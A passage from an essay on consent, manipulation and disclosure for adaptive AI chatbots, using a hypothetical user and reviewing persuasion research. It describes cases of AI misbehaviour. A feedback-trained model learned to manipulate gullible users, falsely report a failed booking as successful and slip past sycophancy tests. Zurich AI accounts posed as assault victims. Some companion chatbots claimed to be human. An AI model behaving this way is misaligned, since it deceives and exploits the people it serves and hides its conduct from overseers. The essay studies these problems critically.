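Ruth may also stay because the chatbot has changed what she wants. Suppose she would have refused in January to let it read her email. Over the spring, it occasionally mentions that it could do much more if it saw her messages from employers, and it is kind to her about her father. When the provider asks for access in June, she agrees at once and means it.

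Consent protects Ruth because what the provider may do depends on what she wants. If the provider can change what she wants, it can produce the agreement it needs, and her agreement becomes weak evidence that it has treated her properly. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the chatbot convinced her by honestly explaining how email access would help her job search, she has learned something. So it matters how the chatbot influenced her.

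### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

One person persuades another by showing how an action fits reasons the other already has, or by honestly presenting relevant facts. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, give the example of Elizabeth, who wants Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run and points out that his marathon is only a month away. Coercion, by contrast, means threatening to make someone worse off unless they comply, as a robber does.

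Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" for influence that isn't coercive but still fails to respect a person's autonomy. A seller who says a broken bike works perfectly manipulates the buyer by deception. A Hare Krishna member who hands a stranger a flower and then asks for a donation manipulates her motives, because she gives out of a sudden urge to repay him that she would reject on reflection. A man who invites a loyal friend to an expensive dinner, planning to "forget" his wallet, manipulates the friend's circumstances so that paying the whole bill becomes the most reasonable option.

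A provider could tell Ruth that it reads her email only to find job offers when it also uses the messages for advertising. It could have the chatbot do her several small favours before asking for access. Or it could let her build her job search around a free feature, while planning from the start to require email access if she wants to keep using it.

Mandava and Millum think that all manipulation wrongs people to some extent, but that only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent. The stranger with the flower knows what the man is asking for and can easily walk away. They compare her with someone under threat, and argue that a threat controls a decision only when it leaves no reasonable alternative.

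This seems right about the flower, because the stranger still prefers not to donate and may be cross with herself by the evening. But after months with a chatbot, Ruth's considered preferences may have changed, so that when she reflects in June she endorses the trust the chatbot has built. Its influence then passes a test that asks what she would reject on reflection. It would be better to ask what she would have wanted without the influence, which Mandava and Millum also mention, but nobody can observe what that would have been.

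### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising supposedly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* objects that this description is too narrow. Someone can manipulate a friend by making her feel guilty, or by doing her a favour so that she feels obliged, without disabling her capacity to think.

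Another view is that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and they still seem manipulative. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. A person may notice that someone is trying to influence her and still fail to resist because she is mistaken about the purpose.

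How much disclosure can achieve for AI depends on this dispute over whether manipulation has to be hidden. Manipulation doesn't require secrecy. As Mandava and Millum point out, people can see through the trick with the flower and still hand over their money. Likewise, if a provider discloses that its chatbot uses guilt to keep people subscribed, and the guilt keeps working, the chatbot is still manipulating them. Secrecy makes manipulation worse because it takes away the chance to resist. But disclosure may weaken the influence, as it did in the experiment on chatbots' persuasive intent described earlier.

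### Whether a person can consent to manipulation

Someone who wants to stop smoking may ask a hypnotist for help. If hypnosis works as people imagine, it changes her behaviour without engaging her reasoning, yet the hypnotist doesn't seem to wrong her. Mandava and Millum's view allows for this, because they object to making a person's decisions less rational *without her consent*. But she consented only to help with quitting smoking. If the hypnotist also plants a wish to book ten more sessions, he does something she never permitted, and her eagerness to book them doesn't justify it.

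A harder case is a client who asks her coach to push her hard and ignore her excuses, then tells him during a run that she wants to stop. If he treats every protest as a withdrawal of consent, he can't do what she hired him for, but if he ignores them all, she can't withdraw her consent. They could agree beforehand on a word that really means stop. This works only if she can still judge when to use it, so the coach may shame her into running another mile but shouldn't try to make her ashamed of using the word.

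People also ask chatbots to change their minds, as the journalist Becca Caddy did for TechRadar in *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe* (2026). Users who make this request choose the subject, know what the chatbot is trying to do and can end the conversation. If the chatbot only offers arguments, it hardly needs their permission. Permission matters more if the chatbot uses other methods, such as playing on their fears, but it would cover only the beliefs they put forward. It presumably wouldn't cover invented facts, because these users want to find out whether their views hold up against the best opposing arguments.

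So people can consent to some manipulation, at least when they choose what it should change and keep the judgement they need to stop it. Ruth never invited the chatbot to try to change her attitude to privacy, which is part of the judgement she would use to stop it.

### How well chatbots persuade

The evidence comes mostly from experiments on political opinions. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people held short online debates. The researchers randomly matched each person with another participant or with GPT-4, and assigned each participant a side. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should wear uniforms, before and after the debate.

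GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without that information, its persuasiveness did not clearly differ from a human's. The original paper also reported that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than the ordinary version, but this result came from a calculation error. The corrected result, published in Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), isn't statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

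A much larger study suggests that personalisation helps a little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion. To personalise the conversations, the researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts about her, such as her age and party. A chatbot might have far more information about Ruth after five months, so the study doesn't show that long-term memory would add as little.

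Instructions and training made more difference. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, but those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

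Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more. It was also better than professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

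Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

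This complicates the idea that open argument is always respectful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. In these conversations, the unconstrained AI made about 37 factual claims in a median of 14 minutes. A person could reject all of them but would have time to inspect only a few. If a chatbot gave Ruth 37 reasons to share her email, she might be less able to decide than if it gave her three good ones, even if it hid nothing from her.

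The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a permission stays in force even if the opinion behind it fades. If the chatbot persuades Ruth and the provider asks for access straight away, the chatbot can still be reading her email months later, when she may no longer find the argument convincing. People may hold on longer to opinions they have acted on, so these figures might not apply exactly to Ruth's situation. Still, the provider could easily wait a few days before asking.

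### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects in these studies haven't appeared in the real world. A field experiment published the same month supports this claim. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and recruited people to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups for another eight weeks.

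One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, at most once per conversation and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, but the third finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

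One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to mention it. But even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were brief, and people who received more of them weren't more persuaded.

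Some users also seem to have noticed the persuasion. Those in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. But they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more alert than ordinary users.

These results should reduce the fear that a company could easily plant a political opinion in millions of people. They are weaker evidence about Ruth's attitude to the chatbot itself. Basic income comes up in only some conversations, but every conversation can affect how much she trusts the chatbot and what she tells it.

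A smaller test within the same study is closer to her case. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either favourable towards social media or balanced. The favourable version made attitudes more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can apparently shift people's attitudes towards something they are already discussing, and part of that shift can last.

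### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who didn't know they were in a study. The test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reports that AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over four months, and that replies personalised to the user had the highest success rate, at 18%. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

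The researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The university confirmed that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before (Ho, 2025, Washington Post). A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The university considered the risks minimal but later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish.

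Members of r/ChangeMyView arguably gave some consent to persuasion, since they ask others to change their minds and accept arguments from strangers whose motives they don't know. An argument is equally good whoever writes it, but someone who says "I am a survivor of sexual assault" is also giving testimony, which supports a conclusion only if it is true. Inventing such testimony is deceptive manipulation on Mandava and Millum's account. The members had also joined a forum whose rules excluded AI-generated comments, and posting an opinion there isn't agreeing to take part in an experiment.

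The researchers may also have overstated the need for secrecy. Velez and colleagues could measure covert influence on people who knew they were in a study. Knowing this may have weakened the effect, but it is reasonable to accept a less precise result in order to ask people first. The moderators said they had helped other researchers who approached them beforehand.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also reports that the AI's instructions said the users had given informed consent and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy, though nobody had asked the users. A provider could make the same false claim to a persuasive chatbot, since a model has no way of checking it.

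### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

A provider can end up with a manipulative chatbot without intending to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen when a model is trained on users' ratings, a method companies were becoming more interested in. They had a small Llama model talk to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

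The model learned to do whatever earned approval. When simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, it learned to encourage them. In another test, where the user couldn't see that a booking had failed, the model learned to say it had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the simulated users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from signs that they were gullible or dependent, and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

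The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which also used users' ratings, was a milder real case. It flattered people in general rather than singling out vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

A thumbs-up is a small expression of agreement. If a provider trains a chatbot to win approval and then cites that approval as evidence that users accept the chatbot's behavior, the training has partly produced that evidence. The evidence is least reliable for the most vulnerable users. If Ruth were one of the 2%, she might rate the chatbot highly because it had learned to tell her what she wanted to hear.

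### Whether later approval makes earlier consent valid

Suppose that in June Ruth learns how the chatbot has influenced her and says she is glad it did. The provider might argue that no harm was done and that she has now approved everything since January.

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, reject this kind of reasoning. In their example, Riya refuses to sleep with men who are in relationships. Owen is married but tells her he is single, and they have sex. When she later discovers the truth, she is surprised that she doesn't mind. Bromwich and Millum argue that her consent was still invalid, because Owen controlled her decision by lying about something he knew would settle it, and her later change of attitude can't change that.

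The same reasoning applies to regret. If Owen had told the truth and Riya had slept with him anyway, her consent would have been valid even if she felt terrible afterwards. Bromwich and Millum criticise Dougherty's earlier view that a person consents only to what she would still accept if she knew everything about it. They think this view makes consent depend too much on how people feel afterwards.

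If they are right, Ruth's happiness in June can't repair consent that the provider obtained in January by hiding something important. Nor could her regret undo consent that was sound. Her approval could still count, for example, as forgiveness or as permission to continue the practice. But the chatbot may have shaped her approval too, so we need a way to tell whether her preferences in June are a good enough basis for consent.

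The values a person acquires through persuasion can't be disqualified merely because they are new. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person cares about and she can't know beforehand what it will be like. Becoming a parent is the usual example. If valid consent required people to foresee what they would come to value, nobody could validly agree to have a child.

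In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew examines how preferences form under unjust social pressure. He imagines someone who offers a guest an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Her generosity is now genuine, but it still seems wrong for the guest to take the ornament. In another case, a patient chooses risky surgery because his society has taught him that a life without productive work is worthless. His consent also seems less than fully effective.

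Holt never wanted children but has one to escape social stigma and a partner's demands. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. For example, imaginative play once looked dull but comes to seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks Holt's later consent to a second child would be fully effective, even though the pressure that led to the first was unjust. Holt's preferences changed through attention to parenthood itself, which left Holt room to make up their own mind. By contrast, the person with the ornament had little such room, and the patient lacked access to other ways of thinking.

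The distinction applies to Ruth. Suppose the chatbot criticises her letters bluntly, and she dislikes this until she sees the letters improving. She now prefers blunt criticism for reasons like Holt's. But if the chatbot is warm when she confides in it and cooler when she holds back, and she comes to like confiding, she is closer to the person with the ornament. And if it has gradually become her only source of advice, she may share the patient's problem, because nobody else is there to suggest that she is telling it too much.

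But a chatbot makes the distinction harder to apply. Holt pays attention to a child, who exists whatever anyone says about parenthood, while Ruth often pays attention to what the chatbot writes, and the provider can influence what it includes or leaves out. She may feel that she has examined the matter closely and made up her own mind when she has seen only one side of it.

### The objection that all conversation changes people

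Friends, teachers and novels change what people want, and nobody asks permission first. Pettigrew himself notes that outside influences shape nearly all our preferences. If such influence invalidated consent, nobody could consent to anything, and it seems unfair to object only when the influence comes from a chatbot.

Several replies point to differences between AI and human persuaders. *Artificial Influence*, a 2023 analysis of AI-driven persuasion, observes that AI doesn't get tired or have a reputation to protect in the way people do. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, notes that we can ask a person what they want and decide whether to trust them. These differences are real but not decisive, because a company has a reputation even if its chatbot doesn't, and people lie about their motives.

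There is better evidence that people respond differently to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change. Arguing back is one of the main ways people test what they hear, so Ruth may be testing the chatbot's suggestions less than she would a friend's.

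Even so, the objection holds for most of what a chatbot says. If Ruth's taste in music or her view of basic income changes after an honest discussion, nothing has gone wrong, and neither change permits the provider to do anything new.

The email case is different because the party that influences Ruth also receives her permission. A friend who talks her into trusting people more doesn't usually get access to her correspondence as a result. We already hold people to a stricter standard when they both shape someone's wishes and benefit from that person's consent, as with a doctor who sedates a patient before asking her to agree to an operation. Holding a provider to the same standard doesn't single out AI, because the standard already applies to humans.

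A provider could meet this standard by keeping the chatbot's persuasive abilities away from decisions about Ruth's own permissions, including whether she stays. If she asks whether to share her email, the chatbot can tell her what it would read, what the provider would do with it and what she would gain. It shouldn't raise the subject at the end of a conversation about her father, or use what it remembers of her fears to make the case. Nor should Ruth's agreement at sign-up be enough to lift this restriction, because she would be permitting the provider to influence every later permission. (EU law goes further and bans some manipulative techniques outright.)

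Such a rule wouldn't cover every case. A chatbot that is good company will also make Ruth more willing to agree to things, even if it never mentions her email. A chatbot designed to be likeable for its own sake might have much the same conversations with her as one designed to be likeable in order to get more data, and Ruth couldn't tell from the conversations which one she was using.

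## What disclosure would require

Only the provider knows whether it designed Ruth's chatbot to be good company or to get more data out of her. If the answer could change her decision to use it, the provider has to tell her.

### What Ruth needs to know

Under the same test, at least five facts about an adaptive system are material. Ruth needs to know that the system adapts to her, because otherwise she will take its praise for her cover letter as the praise anyone would get. She also needs to know what information it adapts to, including what it infers, since that affects what she chooses to tell it. Someone who asks for bands like Nirvana doesn't expect to be revealing her age.

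The most important of the five is probably whose goals the adaptation serves. The same warm reply could come from a system trained to give useful advice or from one trained to keep people subscribed, so the provider should name what it measures and rewards, such as users' ratings, time spent or renewals. Ruth also needs to know the limits of the adaptation, because without them there is no agreed range for her to accept. The provider should also disclose known tendencies, such as becoming less reliable in long conversations. Ruth needs to know how to stop the adaptation and what will remain if she does.

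A vague notice might read, "We may use your information to personalise and improve your experience." A specific one for the same hypothetical chatbot could read:

> This chatbot adapts its answers to you using your past chats and what it infers from them, which may include your age and mood. We train it to give answers that people rate highly, and we test whether changes to it make people use it more. It may adjust its tone, its examples and how much it explains. It will not base recommendations on your health, praise your work to please you, or try to persuade you to share more data or keep paying. In long chats it tends to agree with people more. Turning off Memory in Settings stops it from adapting to past chats but does not delete what we have stored.

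Somebody could show that a sentence in the second notice was false, which is nearly impossible with the first. A provider might not want to publish the sentence about making people use the chatbot more, but as *Montgomery* suggests, if it expects a fact to put users off, it has good evidence that the fact is material.

Promises about a model's behaviour are harder to write honestly, because training influences that behaviour without guaranteeing it. If a provider can't promise that its chatbot won't flatter people, the provider should say roughly how often the chatbot does so.

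The notice takes about half a minute to read, and users can open further detail if they want it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this layered design. It reports interviews with 12 people about an early version of an interface that warns of manipulation. Participants read short labels attached to the chatbot's messages and opened explanations when they wanted them, but rarely used a side panel that listed everything.

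### When to tell her

A notice at the start reaches Ruth before the chatbot has influenced her, while she can still leave without losing anything. But at that point she knows least about how she will end up using it. Hine, in *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems*, adds that people impatient to reach a service may not think hard about a choice that stands in their way. A notice at the start can cover changes within the range it describes, but not a change nobody had planned.

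Asking for consent when something changes gives the user a more concrete question, but the danger is that the provider chooses when to ask. In *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) examined a feature that lets other companies' apps on Amazon's Alexa ask for personal data by voice. In Amazon's sample dialogue, someone requests a ride to the Space Needle, and the app then asks for their name, location and phone number. By default, Alexa prompts people again if they haven't answered within eight seconds. Refusing will probably end the booking, so people may agree to avoid starting again elsewhere. Seymour and colleagues also cite research suggesting that smartphone users grant more permissions when an app asks in the middle of a task, especially if it gives a poor reason or none.

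Ruth would face similar pressure if the chatbot asked for her email halfway through an application due that night. The provider should instead ask her outside the conversation, before the change takes effect, and treat silence as a no.

Asking users for consent at intervals could catch changes that build up slowly. Medical researchers have developed a version called dynamic consent, in which participants use an online interface to make detailed choices about their involvement, change those choices later and ask the researchers questions. It suits projects that reuse people's samples for years, because each new study gives participants something definite to accept or refuse. A chatbot that adapts all the time has no separate studies to approve, but its provider could still offer separate choices about memory, inferences, advertising, experiments and training.

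Hine combines dynamic consent with the model of sexual consent that many American universities teach. On that model, a person agrees to a specific activity, must agree again if the activity changes, and can stop at any time. Under Hine's proposal, users would take short educational modules about an AI system's effects, preferably prepared with an independent body. They would take a refresher after every major update and at least once a year, and more often for riskier services. Facebook, for example, would have to explain its targeted advertising more often than Spotify explains its music recommendations.

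The most useful part of the model is the idea that accepting a risk isn't the same as accepting the harm. Hine thinks that a platform that notices a user becoming more polarised should alert them, invite them to reconsider their consent and try to prevent the harm, even if it warned them about polarisation at the start. Likewise, if a provider can see that Ruth has stopped talking to anyone else about her father, a warning about emotional reliance in January isn't enough. (The provider would have to monitor her to notice this, which itself needs her permission.)

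The modules are less convincing. Sexual partners can see each other's reactions and adjust at once, whereas a yearly module sounds more like compulsory workplace training. Hine admits that requiring modules may look like overreach, but compares them to driving lessons because careless use of these systems can harm other people. Requiring them seems a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a cover letter, though it may be fair for a news feed that reaches billions.

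### How often to ask

People who receive too many consent requests stop reading them. In Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, eight experts on privacy, security and voice assistants rated 41 possible requirements for consent by voice, then commented on the disputed ones and could revise their ratings. They were unenthusiastic about asking users to renew their consent. One predicted "customer fatigue / habituation / lack of attention", and another thought that asking once should be enough.

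The eight experts gave opinions about fatigue rather than measurements of it, and they were mostly considering simple permissions, such as letting an app see a home address. Sharing an address means much the same thing a year later, but talking to a chatbot may come to mean something different. Their worry is still serious, because if Ruth gets used to clicking yes, every extra request gives the provider another permission that she hasn't considered.

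A reasonable compromise is to ask for consent only to material changes and to keep the user informed in between. Twice a year, for example, the provider could send Ruth a summary of what it has changed since the last one, what it now infers about her and how her own use has changed. She wouldn't have to agree to anything, and if she ignored the summary, her permissions would stay as they were.

The experts much preferred letting people set general rules once, so they would have fewer decisions to make. One objected that consent has to be linked to a purpose, so a company can't collect "blanket consent". But this objection applies only to giving permission. Ruth can't give informed consent to every future use of her health information, because she doesn't know what those uses will be, but she can refuse them all. A page of standing refusals would also let her state the conditions that she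 couldn't state when she signed up.

### When a change is material enough to ask again

Hine would exempt small technical fixes from the refreshers, which is sensible, but the size of an engineering change is a poor guide to its effect on users. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle. It would be better to judge a change by what it does to the person who consented. A provider should ask for renewed consent if a change does any of the following:

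- It uses a new kind of information about her, or draws a new kind of inference.
- It serves a new purpose, or gives someone else control of what she has shared.
- It removes a limit that the provider had promised.
- It takes the chatbot's behaviour outside the agreed range, compared with the version she accepted and not just with the previous one.
- It affects something that she has told the provider she cares about.

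Shorter answers would normally meet none of these criteria. Advertising based on Ruth's conversations meets the second, even if it takes little code. The sale of a company might also meet it, because people who confided in that company haven't agreed to confide in the buyer. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that the companion platform Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and warns that someone could buy or license the data from its users' conversations.

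The last criterion follows *Montgomery* in allowing for what a particular person cares about. Most users might welcome gentler feedback, but if Ruth has asked the provider to tell her before its chatbot becomes less blunt, the change is material for her. The provider knows this from her request, so it doesn't have to search her conversations.

It will sometimes be unclear whether a change needs the user's consent. Unnecessary requests add to the user's fatigue, but a change made without asking may exceed what the user permitted. In these cases, the provider should ask if the information is sensitive or the effects are hard to undo, and otherwise just announce the change. The provider can also remove a harmful trait from the system without permission, but should still tell the user.

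### Whether warnings protect people

The simplest warning tells people that they are dealing with an AI, and it doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much participants' opinions changed. In Tomaino's studies, people who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more.

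Knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, analysed an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users. One knew the conversations weren't real but said the character "has always felt real to me". Bhat recommends showing users, within the conversation, whether a character has memory, who made it and what shapes its emotional behaviour.

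Warning people about what an AI is doing can make its manipulation much less effective. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For about half of them, an interface labelled the manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and explained the tactic and the hidden goal behind it. People's beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and by 3.3 points with them.

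The interface had an unusual advantage, though, because the researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic before each reply, and the interface used that plan. When they had another model try to detect manipulation from the text alone, its judgments hardly agreed with those of two human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A provider could inspect its own chatbot's plans, but a chatbot that has learned from people's ratings to flatter them might do so without writing down a plan.

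About 40% of the messages from people who got the warnings still showed no resistance. The warnings lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and reliability more than their intention to follow its advice. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment can't show how many would have left the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to continue. They also cite evidence that disclosure can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

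*Knowledge Isn't Power* describes a starker example from research on social robots. Participants doing a menial task knew that they could quit at any time, but when they tried to, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. *Knowledge Isn't Power* also reviews evidence that people respond more strongly to physical robots than to characters on a screen, so Ruth would probably find a chatbot easier to refuse. But she could still find it hard to leave, even if she knew that she was free to.

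Disclosure therefore seems to reduce influence without removing it. It may be enough to make Ruth's first decision to use a persuasive chatbot an informed one, but it doesn't do the same for the decisions she makes later under the chatbot's influence. So even if a provider discloses that its chatbot presses people to stay, it can't treat their staying as consent.

### When the chatbot asks for consent

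A chatbot could explain all this to Ruth better than a page of terms. IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) summarises an argument that software could automate either side of consent, by giving notice for the company or by choosing for the user. In that argument, both might improve on take-it-or-leave-it terms, but the aim should be a partnership in which consent continues over time.

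There is good evidence that chatbots can explain consent forms. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary online consent form with a chatbot called Rumi, which went through the form section by section and answered questions. Among 238 people joining a survey about social media use, those who used Rumi scored 61% on a test of how well they understood the form, compared with 46% for those who read it alone. Rumi users also spent nearly eight minutes on the form, compared with just over one minute for the others, so some of the improvement may come from taking longer.

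Participants who used Rumi also trusted the researchers more and then gave better answers to the survey's open-ended questions. Xiao and colleagues count these as benefits, which is fair for an academic survey. But if a friendly explanation of data collection makes people more trusting and forthcoming, a company that wants data has a reason to provide one.

Ruth's chatbot could go further by tailoring its request to her. It could ask for email access on an evening when she is grateful for its help, and mention that this would leave her more time for her father. Everything it told her might be true, but the timing and wording would be those most likely to make her agree.

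Some tailoring is good. A chatbot that notices Ruth has misunderstood "inference" should explain it again in simpler words. But the provider should prevent the chatbot from adapting to whatever makes her agree. It could do this by never training the chatbot on whether users accept requests, and by keeping the chatbot's memories of Ruth out of the explanation unless she asks how a change would affect her. The request itself should have the same wording for everyone and appear on a separate screen. The experts on voice assistants similarly agreed that a consent request should be clearly distinct from the app that wants the data, for instance by using a different voice.

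A provider might also try to predict a user's answer instead of asking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that this can be difficult even for a minor choice. Its 87 participants compared pairs of replies to their own past questions, one written with the help of their memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. A language model predicted their clear preferences with 59.6% accuracy, and a model trained for the purpose reached 72.8%. Even participants' own earlier choices were imperfect predictors, since the ten who judged some of the same pairs again three days later picked the same side only 68% of the time.

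Even a perfect prediction that Ruth would agree wouldn't be consent. If her neighbour knows she would lend him her car, he still has to ask before taking it. Asking gives her the chance to refuse, to add a condition, or to change her mind for a reason he hadn't thought of. Doctors sometimes act on what an unconscious patient would probably want, but only because they can't ask. A provider can ask Ruth the next time she opens the app.

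Predicting Ruth's answer is also different from applying Dougherty's due diligence principle, which uses evidence about what she meant by a consent she has already given. Evidence about what she would say to a new question doesn't show that she has answered it. Prediction can still help a provider decide what to propose. If the provider expects most users to object to a change, it could drop the change without asking them.

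### What the law requires providers to say

Current disclosure laws for chatbots require much less than this. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). It requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026). It presumably is obvious for ChatGPT, so the duty may add nothing there.

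Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) lists three other duties under Article 50, which cover synthetic content; deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest; and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The duty on emotion recognition comes closest to covering adaptation, since it requires companies to tell people when such a system is operating on them. But the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the duty would generally not apply to a chatbot that infers from Ruth's typed words that she is lonely and becomes warmer as a result.

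Two American states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to notify users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human. If the company knows that the user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder every three hours and suggest a break. Both laws also require procedures for responding to suicidal users, which are a more substantial protection than the notices.

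Some companion chatbots contradict even the basic notice that they are AI. In November 2026, Phillips asked several of them whether they were human. Pi replied that it was an AI, but a chatbot on the platform Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". There were only a few exchanges, some of the chatbots were playing fictional characters, and a platform may display a notice elsewhere on the screen.

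New York and California both use adaptation to decide which products their laws cover. New York's definition includes remembering earlier conversations and preferences to personalise later conversations, and California's refers to "adaptive, human-like responses". But neither law requires a company to tell users what its chatbot remembers, what it infers or what the personalisation is for.

Other EU laws come closer. The GDPR requires companies to tell people why they are using personal data, and to tell them again before using it for a new purpose. This would cover a decision to use Ruth's memories for advertising, but not an update that makes the chatbot more flattering without any new use of her data. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main factors that determine what their recommendation systems show people, and any options for changing those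 factors. A similar rule for chatbots would give Ruth much of the information in the specific notice, but she would have to find it in the terms.

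## What withdrawal would require

Withdrawal means ending a permission and, where possible, undoing what the other party did under it. According to the notice for Ruth's hypothetical chatbot, turning off Memory wouldn't delete what the provider had already stored, so if she regrets mentioning her father, turning it off does only part of what she wants. For a chatbot user, withdrawal can mean four different things.

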